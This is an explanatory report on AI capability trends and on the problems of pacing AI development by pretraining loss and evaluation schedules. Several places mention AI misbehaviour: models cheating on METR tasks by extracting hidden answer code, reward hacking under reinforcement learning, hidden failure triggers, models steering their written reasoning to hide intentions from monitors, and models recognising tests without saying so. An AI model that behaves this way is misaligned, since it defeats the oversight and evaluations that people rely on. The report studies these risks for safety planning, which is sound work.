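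On the first three metrics, the separate lines fit best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, so the data show that progress accelerated but not the exact shape of the acceleration.

In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. The trend lines fitted to the two groups are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

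That jump would have been easy to miss. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models comes with a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score nine times out of ten. In mid-September 2024, the range was 127 to 138, and o1-mini scored 136.6. Only the full o1 was outside the range, scoring 142.7 in December, when the upper limit was 139. A developer looking for unusual scores would have had no reason for alarm at the first reasoning model, although it began a much steeper trend.

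No one could have drawn the steeper line at that point either, because it requires scores from at least two reasoning models. A line through the scores of o1-mini and o1 rises by 23 points a year and predicts 157 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. The separate lines therefore describe the break well but would not have predicted it.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the data best. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which converts the same benchmark into task lengths, also finds that a single curve fits well from June 2023 to February 2026.

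The three metrics that accelerated mainly measure programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much. It also notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation per answer within the same few months, so the data cannot separate their effects.

### Time horizons

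The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define it as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR fits the curve

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's ability and β sets how quickly success declines with length. The horizon is the t at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β). With α = 7 and β = 1 it is 128 minutes, and the model completes 73 per cent of tasks half that long.

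Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold |

The choice of period greatly affects how long a safety margin lasts. If the best model has a time horizon of 5 hours and a developer wants stronger safeguards in place by 40 hours, the margin is three doublings. That would take 19 months at the slowest of these rates and 9 months at the fastest. The choice of tasks also matters. For models since 2023, METR's older task set gave a doubling time of 165 days, compared with 131 days for the newer set.

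The newest horizon estimates are also the least certain. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest would take people. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In June 2026, METR found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the answer.

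*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), exponential growth continued for some abilities, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a similar gap in everyday work. At 80 per cent reliability, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its internal work.

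### Statistical criticism of the trend

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

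A steadily improving model would pass through the flat stretch quickly, so its true horizon would jump without any jump in ability. METR's published figures mostly avoid this problem. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, and after rescaling, their estimates nearly matched METR's original horizons, so METR's plot may be a better record of ability than of task length. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth so far, but they see no reason why the relation between length and difficulty should stay the same for longer tasks.

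Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, question the extrapolation itself. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data up to November 2025 and found that it was steepest in June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at that point, so the implied ceiling was between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded that within days of the paper's release, even at the low end of its interval.

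Their second model, which does better, multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for base ability and one for reasoning. It follows METR's forecast until July 2026 and then levels off. METR's November results count against that plateau, but the model still offers a plausible account of the acceleration, in which growth slows as developers exhaust one technique and speeds up when they find another. Ge and colleagues tested their curves only on the data they had fitted, and stress that they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are. If they are right about the mechanism, forecasting the trend requires predicting the invention of new techniques.

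### Solved or not solved

The most dramatic changes were in mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, unpublished problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. When Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, every model tested, including o1-preview, solved less than 2 per cent. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent. Epoch AI tested the public version in April 2025 and measured only about 10 per cent. It suggested that OpenAI's score might have been higher because OpenAI used more computation per answer, better supporting software or a different selection of the problems.

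In August 2026, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined whether AI had sped up discovery as a whole. The results differed by field:

- **Software vulnerabilities** accelerated sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026, about eleven times the earlier rate. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited grew much less.
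- **Mathematics** probably accelerated. AI helped to solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which a counterexample refuted.
- **Optimisation** showed no clear acceleration in any of seven series. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept improving by about 50 rating points a year.

METR offers several possible explanations, including differences in spending and in how much companies disclose. How progress is measured may also contribute. A vulnerability or a proof counts only once somebody has found it, whereas a chess rating can rise by any amount. Steady improvement in AI could therefore cause a sudden burst of discoveries in security and mathematics without a similar jump in chess ratings, much as exact-match scoring turns steady gains into jumps.

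Lists of famous unsolved problems exaggerate this effect because they leave out every problem mathematicians have already solved. Suppose mathematicians have solved every problem up to difficulty 100, and the ten that remain have difficulties from 101 to 110. An AI system that improves by 10 points a year solves none of the ten when it reaches 90 or 100, and all of them within the following year.

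Results from the autumn test this explanation. In August, METR counted six of the seven Millennium Prize problems as open. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Live Science (September 2026) reports in "Why would you ruin your career?" that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for the case without an outside force, as Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...".

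These results are consistent with capability rising steadily until it crossed a threshold, since nobody had a scale for partial progress on the problem. A result on the matrix-multiplication exponent fits that account less well. The exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size, and it can fall by any amount, so partial progress on it can be measured. METR had listed it among the series without acceleration, because six improvements after 2010 had lowered the record by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. In October, OpenAI published a method that lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six improvements combined. Andreas Maier reports in "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2" (November 2026) that OpenAI published a proof in November that no method can do better.

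A switch from "unsolved" to "solved" cannot explain this jump, because the record is a continuous quantity. But the record measures what people know about multiplication, not how capable AI is. It moves only when somebody completes a proof, and one new idea can move it a long way. Human mathematicians lowered it from 2.81 to 2.38 between 1969 and 1990. The jump is therefore compatible with a steady rise in AI's mathematical ability, but does not establish one. The benchmarks are better evidence of how that ability changed, because they include many problems of varying difficulty. They show a modest jump in late 2024 and a steeper slope afterwards.

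### Counting reinforcement learning and answering time

Much of this change looks smooth when measured against the computation used for reinforcement learning and for answering. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two plots showing that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of each kind of computation.

A plot of capability against total training compute hides growth in reinforcement learning compute. If a developer uses 99 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning, then raises the latter to 10, reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold but the total grows by only 9 per cent. Any resulting gain in capability looks like a jump on that plot.

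The same reasoning could explain the surprising cyberattack score in the worked example. Suppose each doubling of pretraining compute adds 5 points, and each doubling of reinforcement learning or answering time adds 4. For its next model, the developer doubles pretraining compute and uses eight times as much reinforcement learning and four times as much answering time. The score rises by 5 + 12 + 8 = 25 points, from 40 to 65, without exceeding any of the three limits. The developer did not expect this because it tracked only one of the inputs.

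Answering time makes a safety margin especially hard to set, because users can increase it after the developer has finished testing. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did about 100 years of combined work in less than four days. Extra answering time may also help some models more than others, since METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

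OpenAI could have drawn part of this curve from its own experiments before it released o1. Outsiders lacked that data, and even the published plots gave no figures for the amount of computation. Before anyone had successfully trained such a model, nobody had the data to draw the curve. A safety team in early 2024 could have listed reinforcement learning as an input that might matter, but it could not have known how much doubling the computation used for it would raise scores.

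Forecasts over time were also unreliable, even when the inputs were known. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting 8-hour horizons by then, as developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 hours as a low estimate. By March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this prediction was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

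AI's own contribution to AI research may since have changed the rate of progress again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who forecast AI progress professionally and had long expected AI to speed up AI research, called this degree of acceleration "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

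## OpenAI's proposal to limit AI by pretraining loss

Benchmarks and time horizons measure a model after post-training, while pretraining loss is measured before it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. The company had tracked this figure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the accompanying essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), that AI developers agree on levels of loss that none of them would go below until they can monitor their models better.

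OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since got below 0.8. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37 per cent. At 0.91 the probability is 40 per cent, and at 0.76 it is 47 per cent.

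Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that most other techniques only make use of the intelligence pretraining has already produced. Loss would also still work as a measure if AI systems took over more of the research. Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on loss would still constrain a developer that improved its algorithms to get a better model from the same compute.

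Under the proposal, developers would set a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and a concrete milestone to reach before anyone exceeds it. Pachocki's example milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

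Such a limit works only if each small drop in loss brings a manageable gain in ability. Suppose developers have tested a model with a loss of 0.76, found it safe, and set the limit at 0.73. They are relying on a Lipschitz bound, K, which is the most points the danger score can rise when the loss falls by 0.01. If K is 3, a model at the limit scores at most 9 points more than the tested model. If a fall of 0.01 can add 20 points, a model could become dangerous well before it reaches the limit.

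### The break in February 2026

Two days after the essay appeared, METR published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It describes losses for 13 models and fits two connected straight lines to them, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

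In February 2026, a safety team planning nine months ahead would have expected loss to fall by about 0.017 (0.022 × 0.75). At the new rate, it falls by 0.117 in the same period, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

These numbers look small because loss is an average per token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a fall of 0.017 makes the correct text about 5 times as probable, and a fall of 0.117 makes it about 120,000 times as probable. This ratio shows how quickly small improvements per token compound, as they did with exact-match scores, but it doesn't measure ability, since a program can be written correctly in many ways.

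The break also means that any given margin in loss gives developers less time. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss is between about 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take two years and nine months at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. Progress could become faster still. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports his warning that AI could by then be speeding up its own development.

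The old rate of 0.022 is an average over two very different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. It then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Much of the sevenfold difference arises because the plateau lowered the old average, so the recent pace is less unusual than that figure suggests.

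The break might also disappear if the loss were plotted against training compute instead of dates, as Raschka (2026) requests in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. If OpenAI used about the same amount of pretraining compute for several years and then much more, the loss could follow a single smooth curve in compute. Under an illustrative power law with an exponent of 0.05 and no irreducible loss, a fall of 0.117 from a starting loss of 0.90 would require about sixteen times the effective compute. Without OpenAI's compute figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the scaling law changed or OpenAI moved along it faster.

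### Doubts about the measurement

Loss is averaged per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and every developer has its own. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a piece of code, and −log of that probability is 18. If one model's tokenizer splits the code into 20 tokens, its loss is 0.90. If the other's splits it into 25, its loss is 0.72, even though the two models predict the code equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look much closer to any shared limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion.

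The same problem may affect OpenAI's own series, because the company changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures do not correct for this. If the new tokenizer needed 5 per cent fewer tokens for the same code, the loss of an equally good model would rise from 0.91 to 0.96, enough to hide two years of progress at the old rate. Because GPT-4o came out in 2024, the change could have made earlier progress look too slow, but it could not have produced the steep fall in 2026.

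The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of the measurement. One reason is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general improvement. The sample of code is also small, as OpenAI admits.

The best available check on Ord's concern about code comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all dating from after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and the choice between them hardly affected the relation between loss and ability. This makes the concern less likely to explain the acceleration, but Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models. The acceleration is probably real, though its size is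 uncertain.

### Which abilities came at which loss

As the loss fell, OpenAI's models first learned to converse fluently and later reached expert level in cybersecurity. At a loss of about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, including work on open problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

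Outsiders could hardly have made such a prediction, because OpenAI had kept the scale private. Pachocki has the scale, but he writes that he does not know what abilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and that "we may not be testing for them today". He also expects models at that level to be more aware of being tested, and today's auditing methods to work less well on them.

The list also cannot show that pretraining loss caused the abilities. Between GPT-3.5 and the models that worked on open problems, OpenAI added reinforcement learning and let its models compute for much longer before answering, neither of which changes the pretraining loss. Du and colleagues found abilities that began to improve at a particular loss, but they kept the training text fixed and tested the models before any such additions.

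Anthropic's reply of 4 December provides a more direct test. It was written by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan also published Anthropic's own loss curve. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves, not the levels.

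Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index. These are some of the figures, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points, so a developer might have estimated K as 3.6 points for each 0.01 of loss. But no reasonable K allows for the gap between GPT-4o and o1, which scores 15.5 points more at practically the same loss. GPT-4.5 even scores 12 points lower than o3, although it predicts text better. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

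Ivanov estimated how much ability grows without any improvement in loss. The method was to fit the formula

score = a − b·(loss) + c·(years)

to the 19 open-weight models, where the score is the Epoch Capabilities Index and the loss does not depend on the tokenizer. The constant c is the yearly gain between models with equal loss. It came out at 6.9 points, while the best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year in total. If the same proportion held for the leading companies, a limit on loss would leave AI progressing at about 52 per cent of its former speed, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent.

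That estimate comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would move researchers and computers to other methods, which could raise c. The gains could also shrink. Raschka describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge and post-training as what lets the model use it. If that is right, post-training would eventually run out of knowledge to draw on. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold for the leading companies under a limit.

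Kaplan expects developers to shift their efforts to reinforcement learning and warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, including cheating that the grading program fails to detect. A model with a higher loss but more reinforcement learning could therefore be both more capable and harder to trust than the model the limit prevented. Kaplan would rather combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

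Pachocki himself had named the neglect of other kinds of progress as a challenge, and his proposal allows for "other measurements". A combined limit could include a capability index, but it would lose much of the appeal of loss, which is that developers can forecast it before they train the model.

He also names the unknown floor, or irreducible loss, as a challenge. If the floor is 0.60, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44 per cent of the remaining avoidable loss. If it is 0.30, the same step removes only 15 per cent. Lourie and colleagues found that researchers can hardly determine the floor before the curve flattens. Limits spaced evenly in loss may therefore not be evenly spaced in anything that matters.

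### How a limit can store a jump

A limit on finished models does not stop research into better ones. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that developers could use the time under a limit to find better training methods. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, examined the consequences in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). It considered a simple version of the proposal, in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months.

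Their main worry is overhang, which is progress that developers have made but do not use. Under the limit, companies still have a reason to improve their algorithms, so the overhang grows. If someone then relaxes or breaks the rule, the next model can use all the improvements at once and reach nearly the level it would have reached without the limit. Somebody could also steal or leak the unused methods.

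Suppose developers hold the loss at 0.76 for nine months while research continues at the recent pace. Without the limit, a company that trained a new model every three months would have reached 0.72, then 0.68, then 0.64, and its safety team could have examined the first two models before anyone built the third. When the limit ends, the first new model may go straight from 0.76 to 0.64, a drop three times as large as any of those steps and past the whole range in which Pachocki expects new abilities.

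This is close to the worst case, since research would probably slow down if nobody could test ideas at full scale. If it went at half the pace, the first model after the limit would reach 0.70. Developers can also avoid the jump by lowering the permitted loss in stages, for example by 0.04 every three months, and testing an intermediate model at each stage. The danger is greatest when a company abandons the limit suddenly, because nobody controls the size of the jump.

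Other kinds of limits also create overhang. Larsen and colleagues point out that a rule moving computers from AI research to other uses leaves computers that companies can move back, and that a rule delaying releases leaves finished but unreleased models. They think Pachocki's proposal creates slightly less overhang than a limit on all capabilities would, because companies could keep using improvements in post-training.

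That freedom is also a weakness. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could already turn today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could probably help build even more capable ones without breaching the limit.

They also worry that companies could manipulate the measure. Their extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A less obvious version would give one token in every thousand a probability of e^(−60). This adds about 0.06 to the average loss, so a model with a loss of 0.70 would appear to have a loss of 0.76. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training program and data, or train the model briefly to reveal what it can do. But some cases would be unclear,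 for example if a company had a legitimate reason to train its model to predict several tokens at once.

Despite all this, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI. They think methods for controlling AI, security at the companies and society's preparations are all inadequate. They therefore consider a slowdown urgent and are not very worried about the difficulty of choosing the right loss. Overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress after it ends does more damage than the extra time prevents, and the jump may never come if the limit lasts or developers lift it gradually. They expect people to notice blatant manipulation, and the companies could then amend the standard. They accept that a limit on loss is incomplete, but think it could establish a standard that companies later extend with limits on post-training.

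This is a reasonable case for adopting a limit, but the nine months would help much more if researchers used them to develop the monitoring that Pachocki wants than if they worked mainly on better pretraining. Larsen and colleagues want a third party to judge compliance, and Pachocki does not specify one. They would favour the proposal much more if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms, so that less unused progress accumulated while the limit was in force.

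## How far apart safety evaluations can be

Lowering a loss limit in stages helps only if someone tests a model at each stage, and developers can't test continuously. Between tested models, they have to assume that dangerous abilities grow slowly enough for the next test to catch them. They also have to assume that a model will behave in use as it did in testing, even though users will give it inputs that no tester tried.

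### Testing at every fourfold increase

The best-known rule for spacing tests comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks first published in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required, and committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. To notice in time that a model was approaching that level, it planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It also left a buffer between the test result that would trigger an alarm and the level it considered dangerous.

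In the cyberattack score example, a fourfold increase is two doublings. If each doubling adds at most 5 points, the score can rise by up to 10 points between tests, so for a threshold of 60 the alarm has to go off at 50. A model that scores 49 can then reach at most 59 before the next test.

Other companies chose different intervals. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every twofold increase in effective compute, and Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, set a target of every sixfold increase. At 5 points per doubling, these intervals need buffers of 5 and 13 points. But if a doubling can add 25 points, as it unexpectedly did in the example, the buffer must be 25 points for a twofold interval, 50 for a fourfold one and 65 for a sixfold one. A 65-point buffer is larger than the threshold, so even a model that scored zero would be too close to it.

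Anthropic has since loosened its rule. From October 2024, it required a full assessment when a model's effective compute had increased fourfold in areas relevant to the risks, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that bring out what a model can do. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, if Anthropic could not implement required safeguards immediately, it would reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means until they were ready.

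A third version replaced this system in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, still describes dangerous levels of capability, such as being able to replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached one. It recommends that developers instead make a strong argument for safety at each level, and it publishes its own reasoning in regular risk reports. This avoids relying on a factor of four that nobody had shown to be safe, but outsiders can no longer work out beforehand which test result would be too close to the threshold.

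One of the new thresholds is a rate of change. Anthropic would consider AI research dangerously automated if, among other conditions, AI progress became twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, probably because of AI's own contribution. Its example is effective compute that used to grow ninefold a year and now grows 81-fold. A fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months at the old rate and less than four at the new one, so a company that kept its old testing schedule would miss every other test. It may also be hard to tell when the threshold has been crossed. For example, the plausible range of METR's October estimate extends well above and below a doubling.

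### What the other rules leave to judgement

Google DeepMind calls the capability levels it considers dangerous "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each one. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) quotes this rule from the documentation of DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. This is the argument from the worked example, except that the bound on the rate of change is unstated.

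OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered new frontier models, major changes in how people could use an existing one, and smaller updates that brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The last trigger is partly circular, because a developer has to test an update to find out whether the gain is large. Anthropic faced a milder version of this problem when it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Claude Opus 4.5. A general benchmark that takes little effort to run can show whether a model meets that condition, provided that the dangerous ability does not jump while general ability rises gradually.

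The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers choose what triggers an evaluation, which may be time, training compute, a stage of development or access to new tools. It requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the test and for abilities the test failed to bring out, but doesn't specify how large the margin must be.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. This also affects the spacing of tests, because a company that has not decided whether to accept a 1 per cent or a 10 per cent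 chance of overshooting has no basis for choosing between a buffer of 10 points and one of 30. The grades predate the third version of Anthropic's framework.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* says that one limitation of its assessment of misaligned models is that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The same assessment also claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. That experience is weaker evidence if such tendencies can change suddenly.

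### Cheap improvements between tests

A schedule based on training compute can also fail without any new training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveys techniques such as better prompting, access to tools, and programs that let a model work through a task in steps. It expresses each technique's benefit as the increase in training compute that would have raised the benchmark score by the same amount. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

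A fivefold gain is 2.3 doublings, which is more than the two between Anthropic's original tests. At 5 points per doubling, it adds 11.6 points to the cyberattack score:

| Change after a test score of 49 | Equivalent growth in compute | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold training compute | 4 times | 59.0 |
| One fivefold elicitation gain | 5 times | 60.6 |
| Both | 20 times | 70.6 |
| One twentyfold elicitation gain | 20 times | 70.6 |

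The original buffer covers only the first row. To cover a fourfold scale-up and one fivefold gain together, the alarm threshold would have to be 38.4, which is below the current model's score of 40.

These gains come from benchmarks on which the techniques work well, and two of them may overlap, so a developer should not multiply them all together. A gain also matters only if the test left it out, so a company that tests with the best available tools and prompts needs a margin only for techniques invented later. A three-month rule like Anthropic's first one catches these later techniques if they arrive slowly. Measuring effective compute by pretraining loss misses them, because better prompts and tools don't change the loss.

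More recent results support the same conclusion, though researchers have not always expressed them in terms of compute. The largest came with reasoning models. In Kaplan's comparison, o1 was far more capable than GPT-4o at practically the same pretraining loss, but this required large-scale reinforcement learning, which itself took considerable compute.

METR's *Notes* describe a much smaller intervention from April 2026, in which researchers fine-tuned four reasoning models on a small set of examples of following instructions about how to write their reasoning. On unrelated tasks, the models' average rate of following such instructions rose from 2.9 to 8.8 per cent. The rate is still low, but the ability matters because a model that controls what it writes in its reasoning could hide its intentions from a monitor. If a developer had measured 2.9 per cent and assumed the rate would hold until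 the next model, a little fine-tuning would have made that estimate too low by a factor of three.

Companies that build on somebody else's model have even less control over the interval between evaluations. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with aircraft makers, whose safety argument stays largely valid until the next design change or certification. A supplier may update its language model without notice, so the company may not know that the model has changed since it was tested.

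### What a run of clean tests proves

Even if the model never changes, testers see only a tiny fraction of the inputs it will meet. Statisticians have a simple rule for what follows when n tests produce no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still give at least a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record satisfies

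(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because −log 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 1,000 clean tests, the developer can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.3 per cent. For a service with ten million requests a day, that still allows 30,000 failures a day. Showing that at most one request in a million fails takes three million clean tests.

The rule holds even if the model behaves completely differently on two neighbouring inputs, so it does not require smoothness. It does require that the tests are independent and that the developer draws them from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use. Both conditions are hard to meet. If 1,000 tests consist of 50 scenarios with 20 variants each, and the variants of a scenario always succeed or fail together, then the effective n is 50 and the bound is 6 per cent.

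The second condition can be relaxed a little. If no kind of input is more than K times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most K times the rate in testing, or 3K/n after n clean tests. With 10,000 tests and K = 10, the bound is 0.3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. K limits the change from testing to use, much as the Lipschitz bound L limits the change from one model to the next. Developers rarely know either value.

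For a hidden trigger, there is no finite K. Suppose a phrase that makes the model fail occurs in one real request in a thousand but in none of the tests. The model then fails in 0.1 per cent of its uses, however many tests it has passed. The trigger can be any sign that distinguishes real use from a test, not just a phrase that an attacker has planted, and such a sign may be present in every real request.

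### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* traces reports of it to Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Evaluation awareness has since become harder to detect, because at least one later model behaved as if it recognised a test without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

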